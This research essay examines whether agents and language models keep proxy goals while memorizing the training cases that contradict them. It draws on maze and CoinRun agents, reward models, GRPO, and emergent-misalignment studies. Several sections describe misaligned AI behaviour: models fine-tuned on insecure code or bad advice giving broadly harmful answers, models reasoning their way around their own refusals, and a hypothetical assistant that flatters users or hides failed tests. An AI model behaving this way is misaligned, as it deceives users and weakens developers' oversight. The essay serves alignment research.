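An agent can memorize levels only if it sees them repeatedly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures how many training levels an agent needs to generalize to new ones. Nine agents trained on CoinRun for 256 million steps each, every one with a different number of levels. The ninth kept getting new levels and saw about 2 million. The test levels were all new but came from the same distribution as the training levels, so a gap between training and test performance is a sign of overfitting.

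Game-playing agents overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still noticeably with 16,000. A network can therefore fit thousands of levels in ways that don't fully generalize to new ones, at least when it gets enough practice. With 4,000 levels, it trains for an average of 64,000 steps on each.

The hypothesis requires an agent that plays new levels well and has memorized only where to go in unusual levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* doesn't yet show this kind of memorization, because its generalization gap measures how well agents play in general. An agent that fails in a new level may have fallen into a pit or met an enemy it can't avoid, and the test doesn't separate these failures from going to the wrong place.

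This could happen with a large training set that contains few exceptions. Suppose an agent trains on 100,000 levels, of which 1% are distinguishing. The whole set is large enough to teach it the game, but the 1,000 exceptions are far fewer than the 4,000 levels at which overfitting was still substantial. The agent might then learn to play levels it hasn't seen while memorizing where to go in the exceptions.

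The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were in about this position, with some 2,000 exceptions, and they still learned to get the coin in new levels. One reason may be that learning to notice a coin takes fewer examples than learning to play. Another is that 2,000 steps of practice per level may be too few for memorization. The agents with 4,000 levels had 64,000 steps per level. To match that, an agent with 100,000 levels would have to train for 6.4 billion steps, 32 times as long as these agents did.

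In classifiers, the effect of network size depends on how much weight training gives the rare examples and on what the added capacity does. A larger agent might likewise memorize more odd mazes, or it might recognize cheese more reliably and have less need to memorize. We cannot tell which from the goal experiments, because Langosco and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Brown and Young each used networks of essentially one size. An overfitting curve for ordinary levels would not answer the question either, because a larger network could play better on average and still do worse in the few levels where the goals differ, a pattern that did not show up in the classifiers' average error.

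### Features that turn into goals

The dish experiment suggests that agents tend to pursue whatever feature they learn most easily. Brown and Young studied this preference more systematically. Their main analysis covers 108 agents trained in 8-by-8 mazes. Of these, 12 trained on a single goal object, such as a red cross, and 96 trained on one object and then a second.

Brown and Young then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. In each environment, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. Some of the objects had a color or shape that never appeared as a goal in training.

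Training had not determined what the agents should do with two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, such that the probability of choosing object *A* over object *B* depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near ties, 89.73% of the predictions were right. This figure comes from a larger set of 297 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It shows that each agent's preferences were consistent, so we can reasonably describe one object as more of a goal for the agent than another. It does not measure how well we can predict those preferences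 from training.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than color. A cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Both had received a reward for an object whose color and shape always occurred together, but they learned to pursue different features. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a preference for color. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither color nor shape always has more influence, so a designer cannot assume that one kind of feature is safe.

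The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. Agents trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new one developed less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

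Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which each feature has a value and training raises the total value of the goal object to a fixed level. They write the features of the goal as a vector φ and describe the agent by a small set of variables *w*. A matrix *S* records how easily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another. If training runs to convergence, the update is

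$$w_{\text{after}}=w_{\text{before}}+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi\cdot S\,w_{\text{before}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is the level to which training raises the goal's value. The numerator is the value that the goal still lacks, and the rest of the expression divides this among its features. A simple version makes all features equally easy to learn and sets the level at 1:

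| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, red already has a value of 0.5 from the first stage, so the red cross needs only another 0.5. Red and the cross each gain 0.25, which leaves the cross with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it.

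Memorization had a similar effect in the classifiers, where it removed the remaining loss and with it the pressure to learn the core feature. In these agents, a feature learned earlier supplies part of what the new goal requires, which weakens the pressure to learn a new feature. For the same reason, an agent that first learns a proxy could be slow to learn the intended goal, even if it never memorizes a level. Memorizing mazes would have helped these agents little, because every training episode took place in a new one.

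The full model predicted the agents' preferred objects from their training history in 79% to 88% of the pairs that were not near ties, depending on how one counts episodes in which the agents reached neither object. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single network design and training method. They also note that the advantage of shape over color reflects a known bias of image networks.

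Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one goal over another. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the choice. A memorized exception would be an extreme case, in which the features that make the mouse go to the cheese instead of the corner occur in only one maze. If the features are more general, the mouse will also go to the cheese in new mazes that share them, though these may not be the mazes where it should.

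### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether an agent can keep a proxy goal while memorizing its exceptions. Langosco and colleagues trained on fixed levels and found that exceptions changed the goal, but they did not try networks of different sizes or shares of exceptions between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried much smaller shares, but used new levels in every round. A direct test would vary the share of distinguishing levels, the number of training levels and the network size together.

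The corner game is a good setting because it already has generators for both kinds of maze. Researchers would create a fixed set of *N* mazes, put the cheese outside the corner in a share α of them, and train mice with networks of several widths on this set. They would then test each mouse in the odd mazes from the training set and in new odd mazes. The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

| What the mouse has learned | Finds the cheese in odd training mazes | Finds the cheese in new odd mazes | Goes to the corner in new odd mazes |
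|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Yes | Yes | No |
| The proxy, because failures are too rare to matter | No | No | Yes |
| The proxy with memorized exceptions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate routes, without general navigation | Yes | No | No |

All three quantities have to vary because they affect different things. The share α determines how much reward the proxy loses, while the number of exceptions, α*N*, determines how much the network has to memorize. A set with 1,000 exceptions could contain 10,000 mazes, making the share 10%, or a million, making it 0.1%. Comparing these two sets would separate the effect of the share from that of the number. Varying the width would show whether a network that can memorize more is more likely to keep the proxy.

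The mouse may also fail in the odd mazes for lack of practice, because 200 million steps spread over a million mazes leave only 200 steps for each. Researchers could solve this by playing the odd mazes more often, which corresponds to reweighting in the classifier experiments. If the 1,000 odd mazes take up half of the training steps, each gets 100,000 steps. A mouse that ignores the cheese then loses a lot of reward, so weak incentive can no longer explain a failure in new odd mazes. If the classifier results carry over, wider networks should do well in the odd training mazes but worse than narrow ones in new odd mazes. If wider networks do better in both, memorization is not the main danger in this game.

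A mouse that succeeds in an odd training maze could still be doing so because it sees the cheese there. The researchers could check by moving the cheese to different squares in these mazes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their single layout. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese will follow it, while one that has stored a destination will go to the old square. Changing the starting square would show whether the mouse has stored a destination or only a list of moves.

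The experiment also needs a measure of how much each network can memorize. Researchers could train separate mice on odd mazes with invisible cheese, which a mouse can find reliably only by remembering its position in each maze. If a network can't learn 1,000 hidden positions, it probably didn't memorize 1,000 visible ones either. A mouse might also fail this test because it never came across the cheese while exploring. Training a version of the mouse to imitate the shortest routes would rule out that explanation and make the experiment more like the classifier studies.

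Finally, the proxy must have some advantage over the intended goal. In the dish game, researchers could adjust this advantage by changing the number of layers that show the dish, just as the classifier studies varied the strength of the spurious feature. An experiment that used only an easily visible cheese and a weak proxy might produce no memorized exceptions simply because the intended goal was easier to learn.

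The basic experiment would take relatively little compute. Testing every combination of five shares, five training set sizes and four network widths, with three random seeds each, would require 300 runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues completed a standard run of 200 million steps in either cheese game in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 300 runs would take about 200 processor hours. Wider networks and longer training would add to this, but the main experiments in that study took about 1,200 hours.

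## Whether language models are trained in a way that lets them memorize exceptions

The mouse can store exceptions only if its network has room for them and it meets the same odd mazes often enough. The same conditions apply to language models, but some stages of their training repeat examples much more often than others.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce responses that receive a reward. The reward comes either from an automatic check of the answer or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

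### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. If a dataset has *N* sequences of *S* tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the model has stored

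$$\mathrm{mem}=N S\log_2 V-\big(-\log_2 p(\text{data}\mid\text{model})\big)$$

bits. The first term is the information in the dataset, and the second is the length to which the model could compress it. With *S* = 64 and *V* = 2,048, each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until the amount of information a model stored stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, or some 35,700 sequences. Capacity was proportional to size, at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, in models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. This figure is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

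A model can also predict ordinary text well because it has learned the language. Morris and colleagues therefore compare it with a reference model trained on much more text, and count as memorization only the number of bits by which it predicts the text better than the reference model does. By this measure, a model that works out a sum has not memorized the answer. Similarly, to memorize an exception, a model needs to store only the part of the correct response that its general rule doesn't predict.

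In one set of experiments, models trained on ordinary text memorized more as the dataset grew, until it exceeded their capacity. Memorization then fell, and predictions on new text improved. A possible explanation is that a full model has to save space by using what examples have in common, while a model with plenty of spare capacity does not.

### Pretraining has too much text to fit

Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. A model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which they give as the minimum for contemporary models, could still store only 0.036 bits per token. No such model could memorize all its pretraining text exactly.

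A language model could still memorize particular passages. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in that text, and when the prompt includes more of what precedes the passage. Developers remove duplicates partly for this reason, but they sometimes miss some. Morris and colleagues shortened the sequences in an already deduplicated web dataset to 64 tokens and found that 1–2% were duplicates. After they removed these too, models trained on enough text completed passages from the training set about as often as passages they had never seen.

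The interpolation account therefore does not fit pretraining as a whole. Pretraining matters to the hypothesis mainly because it determines which concepts a model can use when post-training begins.

### Supervised fine-tuning repeats small datasets

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often go through them several times. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on 20,480 math problems with worked solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, normally for eight passes. If every solution had the maximum length, the dataset would contain 336 million tokens. With a vocabulary of up to 262,144 tokens, the model would have to store at most 18 bits per token. A pretrained model already predicts most of the text, so the table also includes an estimate that assumes it has to store only one bit per token.

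| | Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Model with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 6.1 billion bits | 50 billion bits |
| All solutions, at 18 bits per token | 6.0 billion bits | 6.0 billion bits |
| All solutions, at 1 bit per token | 0.34 billion bits | 0.34 billion bits |
| Solutions to 1% of the problems, at 1 bit per token | 0.003 billion bits | 0.003 billion bits |

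If 1% of the examples were exceptions to a proxy, even the smaller model could store them in about a two-thousandth of its capacity. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller models and ignores that many of the parameters already hold useful information from pretraining. But the margin is so large that lack of space is unlikely to prevent memorization.

A model with enough capacity to memorize every exception may instead learn the rule that explains them, or may be trained on each example too few times to memorize it. Morris and colleagues trained a model for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so each sequence in a set of 4 million came up about 500 times. The model still stored only about 80% as much as it did from smaller datasets. Eight passes of fine-tuning repeat each example far fewer times, though a pretrained model may need less repetition.

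Ren and colleagues found that repeating training examples improved generalization. They compared eight passes through about 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000, keeping the number of updates the same. Repetition gave better results on competition math (61.7% versus 48.0%) and on graduate-level science questions (59.9% versus 46.8%), although the training data contained no science. Clear overfitting appeared only when they combined sixteen passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

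These tests measure reasoning skill. They wouldn't show whether a model had memorized good behavior in a few unusual situations, and they give developers a reason to repeat their data.

Some common practices limit memorization. Early stopping leaves less time to fit rare examples. A penalty on changes to the model makes each exception harder to memorize. Many developers also freeze the pretrained weights and train only small added matrices, called adapters.

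An adapter can still be large enough to store exceptions. Consider a model with 32 layers, and add adapters of rank 16 to four matrices in each layer, each 4,096 by 4,096. This adds

$$32\times 4\times 2\times 4096\times 16\approx 16.8\text{ million}$$

trainable parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could store about 60 million bits. That is too little for all the solutions in the example above at one bit per token, but 18 times what the exceptions need. (No measurement here confirms that adapters store as much per parameter as whole models.) The linear classifiers of Puli and colleagues were in a similar position, unable to memorize the whole training set but able to memorize the minority.

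### Reward models resemble the classifiers most closely

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. It scores each response, and the standard training method converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them, using the same formula that Brown and Young used for their agents' choices between objects. The training loss is the logistic loss on this difference, so a reward model is in effect a classifier of pairs. If people usually prefer the longer response because it contains more useful detail, then length is a spurious feature, and the pairs in which the shorter response is better are the minority. A reward model could score responses by length and memorize these exceptions. Each label contains at most one bit, so memorizing 100,000 of them would take up very little of a large model's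 capacity.

If each comparison appears only once in training, memorizing it doesn't reduce the loss on later comparisons. A model that relies on length will keep making errors on new pairs, and those errors will keep pushing it toward a better rule. If training makes several passes over the same comparisons, memorization can remove the errors, as it did in the classifiers.

Disagreement between people makes memorization easier to detect. Suppose that for each pair of responses, three quarters of people would choose the same one, and the dataset records one person's choice. A general rule could then match only about 75% of the choices. If a reward model matched 95% of its training comparisons, it must have memorized many of the choices that went against the majority.

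A reward model that has memorized exceptions may still misjudge a language model's new responses whenever the better one is shorter. A language model trained on its scores could then learn to write long answers because they earn more reward, without memorizing anything. For the language model, this is reward misspecification, even if every original human judgment was right.

### What reinforcement learning can memorize

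Reinforcement learning from checkable answers often uses a method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method scores each attempt by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all attempts fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. So a model that pursues a proxy can learn to behave well in an exception only if it sometimes does so by chance. If it does so 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. One pass through the training problems would usually produce no success on the exception, but 100 passes would almost certainly produce at least one.

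Once the model succeeds, the method gives that success a lot of weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single success among eight attempts gets a score of about 2.6, whereas each success gets a score of 1 if half the attempts succeed. This resembles reweighting in the classifiers. When all eight attempts succeed, the differences in reward are zero again. If the model has memorized how to behave in the exception, the reward no longer pushes it toward the intended goal.

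Training runs differ widely in how much they repeat examples. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about 138,000 attempts, eight per problem, or roughly one pass through 17,000 problems. About 39,000 attempts (28%) were correct, and the model never solved some 7,000 of the problems. The 28% average includes early training, but a run like this is still far from fitting every example. By contrast, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for 100 passes in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*.

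Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Hou and colleagues write the objective as the average reward minus β times the average of $\log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{start}})$, where the two probabilities are those that the new and the starting model give to a response. If the model can adjust its behavior on each problem separately, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a model that starts with a success rate of *q* and earns a reward of 1 for each success, the new success rate is

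$$q'=\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q}$$

| | Starting success rate | With β = 0.1 | With β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation | 90% | almost 100% | 98.5% |
| Exception | 1% | 99.6% | 6.9% |

A strong penalty therefore lets the model improve in ordinary situations but keeps it from memorizing most of the good behavior in exceptions. The failures remain, so a separate check of the rare training situations would find them. A weak penalty makes little difference, and Lin and colleagues did not use a penalty.

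### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Many researchers believe that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes models memorize, while reinforcement learning (RL) makes them generalize. If this were true of exceptions, the training method would matter more than the model's capacity. The claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025), which trained a model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to give compass directions in training, but use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

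Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model, then trained it further with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, both under the new rules.

| Task | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
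| Cards, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The differences are large, especially in navigation, but part of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program had checked it. In the text version of the card game, ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rule by about 6 percentage points, while one round improved it by only 0.5.

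The experiment also involves a different kind of memorization from the one in the hypothesis. The fine-tuning data never contained a card game with another rule, so a model that always counts a king as 10 makes no errors in training and has no exceptions to store. The same was true of the agent that learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always there.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this interpretation with a puzzle in which the model pushes boxes around a grid. In training, the instructions always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". After ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 98% of puzzles with these instructions, but none when the prompt told it to use numbers, letters or symbols instead. When the researchers gave it the new instructions but accepted only the old words, it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but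 it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed in training.

When Lin and colleagues used different words for the moves in every training example, the model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar instructions. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised this to at least 97%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. The comparison is weaker because they chose the best version of each model by its average score on the tests, and because reinforcement learning worked poorly with their other model, which solved only 43% of puzzles even with the original instructions. Every example in their varied data was a counterexample to the habit of using the old words, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when counterexamples are rare.

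Hou and colleagues questioned whether earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning gave both methods equal amounts of data. Their reinforcement learning run used eight attempts per problem, while their first fine-tuning datasets contained one correct solution for each. Reinforcement learning on math raised the average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse. Fine-tuning caught up when they matched the total number of attempts, including incorrect ones. They attribute the improvement to variety, since larger datasets included more of the rarely used solution methods. But 90% of the solutions in their best dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model was partly learning to copy solutions found through reinforcement learning.

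Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on five reasoning tests when both used the same problems and number of updates, though not the same total computation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better in models that handle both pictures and text, and proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports that some apparent advantages over the usual sequence of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training software. The evidence no longer supports a general rule that fine-tuning leads to memorization and reinforcement learning to generalization.

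Reinforcement learning can also teach habits that fail outside the training environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments included a shopping site, a household simulator and a grid world called BabyAI. Training in the household simulator raised the larger agent's score there from 26.6 to 92.0. The average gain in environments the agents had not trained in was only 3.3 points for the smaller agents and 3.4 for the larger ones.

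After training in BabyAI, the larger agent's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, but the shopping site doesn't. Xi and colleagues conclude from the agent's behavior that it had come to depend on the list. As in the card game, training contained no exceptions to this habit. The agent may simply have lost some of its ability to act without a list, so the result doesn't show that it pursued a wrong goal.

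### Two opposite effects of scale

A larger model can store more exceptions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters has about eight times the capacity of one with 1.7 billion. But if the smaller model already has thousands of times the space it needs, the extra capacity may change little. Bombari and Mondelli similarly found that adding parameters to a regression model made no difference once the model was far larger than the dataset.

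A larger or better pretrained model may also learn the intended goal more easily, as Warstadt and colleagues found with grammatical rules. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the model with 14 billion parameters improved on many kinds of task after training on math, while the one with 1.7 billion improved little or got worse after training on the same data. The smaller model kept writing long solutions but did not learn to reason well, which suggests that it had copied the style of the training solutions more than their method.

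In reinforcement learning, a better starting model also behaves well more often by chance. If it does the right thing in an exception 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 83%, compared with 8% for a model that does the right thing 1% of the time. The better model can therefore learn from exceptions that a weaker one would rarely solve. This makes both memorization and real learning more likely, so we can't use it to predict which one will happen.

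Among the agents trained in BabyAI, size had opposite effects on two tasks. At shopping, the smaller agent improved from 15.3 to 28.4 while the larger one got worse. In the household simulator, the smaller one fell from 13.2 to 4.5 and the larger one improved slightly.

Better generalization is not always desirable either. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models reasoned their way into helping in 67% of their responses to such requests, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for a way around any obstacle, including their own tendency to refuse. If so, the models had learned a general pattern that their designers did not want.

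### Where the account could apply

The interpolation account applies only if training repeats a fixed set of examples until the model gets the exceptions right. Some stages of language model training meet this condition more fully than others.

| Stage | Repetition | Room for memorized exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Depends on how many duplicates remain | Only for passages that occur many times, since the text as a whole far exceeds capacity |
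| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 to 16 passes in the main experiments by Ren and colleagues, 15 in those by Lin and colleagues | Ample, especially with small datasets and long training |
| Reward-model training | Depends on the number of passes through the comparisons | Ample if comparisons repeat, little incentive if each appears once |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences | New responses each time, though prompts may repeat | Possible for repeated prompts, but errors in the reward model can teach a proxy without any memorization |
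| Reinforcement learning from checkable answers | From about one pass (Hou and colleagues) to 100 (Lin and colleagues) | Greatest with many passes, a weak penalty and occasional successes in the exceptions |

Later stages of training may not correct what a model learned earlier. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model they had fine-tuned for too long, the model did not recover its ability to use a new rule and kept applying the one from training. A memorized exception could be even harder to correct. If reinforcement learning reused the situations from fine-tuning, the model would already behave well in them and every attempt would earn the same reward, so the proxy would cause no errors for training to correct.

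## How fine-tuned language models generalize from mixed and ambiguous data

A language model can memorize far more exceptions than a fine-tuning dataset is likely to contain. But a model that behaves well in every exceptional training case may instead have learned a rule that covers similar cases. Suppose developers train an assistant to give honest feedback on users' work, and the proxy goal is praise. Most of the work is good, so praise usually earns the reward, but for a few bad pieces only criticism does. By chance, all the bad pieces are business plans.

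| What the assistant has learned | Bad business plans from training | New bad business plans | New bad essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give honest feedback | Criticizes | Criticizes | Criticizes |
| To praise, except when a business plan is bad | Criticizes | Criticizes | Praises |
| To praise, with memorized exceptions | Criticizes | Praises | Praises |
| To praise everything | Praises | Praises | Praises |

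An assistant that criticizes any bad business plan but praises bad essays has learned a rule that depends on context. Researchers who test it only on business plans will conclude that it is honest. If they test it only on essays, they can't tell whether it learned this rule or memorized individual business plans from its training data.

An assistant that praises essays does not necessarily have a proxy goal of pleasing users. It may praise essays out of habit, with no tendency to please users in other ways. We would have more reason to think it has such a goal if it found new ways to please them, such as hiding a failed test.

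### Misleading patterns in 10% and 90% of the data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on three kinds of task: answering questions about a passage, solving school math problems and following writing instructions. For each of nine misleading patterns, they built one training set with the pattern in 10% of the examples and another with it in 90%. They trained the models by supervised fine-tuning or by DPO or KTO, two methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses.

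The table gives average accuracy over the three model sizes, first at 10% and then at 90%.

| Pattern in the training data | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Passages: the answer comes late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Passages: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
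| Math: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Math: correct answers contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Instructions: responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 38.4% → 39.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% |

On two other instruction tasks, average accuracy was below 14% with every method at both levels, so those tasks tell us little.

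The harm seems to depend on whether following the pattern prevents a correct answer, as it does when a model has learned to reply "no answer". A model that adds an unnecessary date can still get the facts right. The math result may have a similar explanation. In an example problem, Shuieh and colleagues told the model to divide its result by 20 so that the answer would fall in the range from 1 to 5. The worked solution still showed sound arithmetic, which could help with larger numbers too.

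The larger drops under supervised fine-tuning in the table may partly reflect more training, because it used three passes through the data and a higher learning rate, while DPO and KTO used one pass.

All these scores come from a wider range of problems than the training data covered. They show that a model can learn to decline to answer, but they don't show whether it memorized the training examples that contradicted that tendency. They also provide no evidence of a proxy goal.

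### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful responses to requests unrelated to programming. Some responses suggested violence as a way to make quick money, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

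The result is relevant to the memorization hypothesis because the training data are ambiguous. Bad medical advice, for instance, fits at least two lessons, "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models tend to learn the broad lesson. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model in the study gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

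To get the narrow lesson alone, they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine. They collected good and bad advice in other fields and measured how far the model's predictions on this text had moved from those of the original chat model. The training objective became

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{medical}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{chat model},\ \text{fine-tuned model})$$

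where the first term is the ordinary loss on bad medical advice and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. The medical questions were not in the training set, so this narrow solution is a rule tied to a context.

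Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions for three sizes of change to the model: a single vector added to its internal activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solution usually reached its lowest loss at a larger norm than the general solution did, and even then its loss on the medical data was higher.

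They then tested how well each solution withstood noise. If *x* is the learned change and *y* a random direction perpendicular to it, the disturbed version is

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

As ε grows, noise replaces more of the original change. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. When the penalty was removed and training continued from the narrow solution, the model returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

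The lower loss of the general solution is surprising, because the training set contains only medical questions and misbehaving elsewhere does not reduce the loss on them. The narrow solution may have a higher loss because it has to detect a medical question before it gives bad advice, and even occasional detection failures raise the loss sharply. Suppose the general solution always gives the next token in the training answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The narrow solution gives it 0.65 in 95% of cases but 0.01 in the other 5%, when its detection fails. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.43 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.64, even though it is usually the better predictor. However, medical questions are easy to recognize, so it is unclear why detection would fail this often.

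Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for narrow solutions, by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No run achieved much better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' findings, though Zhang and colleagues point out that all their schedules may have led to the same kind of solution.

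### What a preference for broad solutions would favor

The preference for the general solution resembles the minimum-norm argument for linear classifiers, because in both cases training favors the solution that needs a smaller change to the weights. In the classifiers, that solution was to rely on a spurious feature and memorize the exceptions. The medical data, however, contained no exceptions to the general solution, because they included no examples of good behavior in other fields.

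The assistant that comments on users' work is like a mouse that can always see the cheese. Honesty, the intended goal, needs no exceptions, while a habit of praise requires the model to memorize the plans it shouldn't praise or learn a condition that covers them. If pretraining has already made honesty easy for the model to represent, a preference for broad solutions should favor it. This would explain why the pretrained models that Warstadt and colleagues tested switched to a grammatical rule after so few counterexamples.

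The same preference does not protect against a proxy that also fits all the data, such as "say whatever the evaluator will reward" or, for the mouse in the corner game, "search near the corner".

Pretraining probably affects which broad solution a model learns during fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues found that, on text from the pretraining distribution, the direction for general misalignment had more influence than the narrow one. An intended goal may not have the same advantage over its proxies.

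We should also not assume that memorizing is as hard for a model as learning a condition. Soligo and colleagues measured how hard it is to restrict bad advice to a whole field, using thousands of examples. A model that memorized ten bad business plans would need to store only ten responses.

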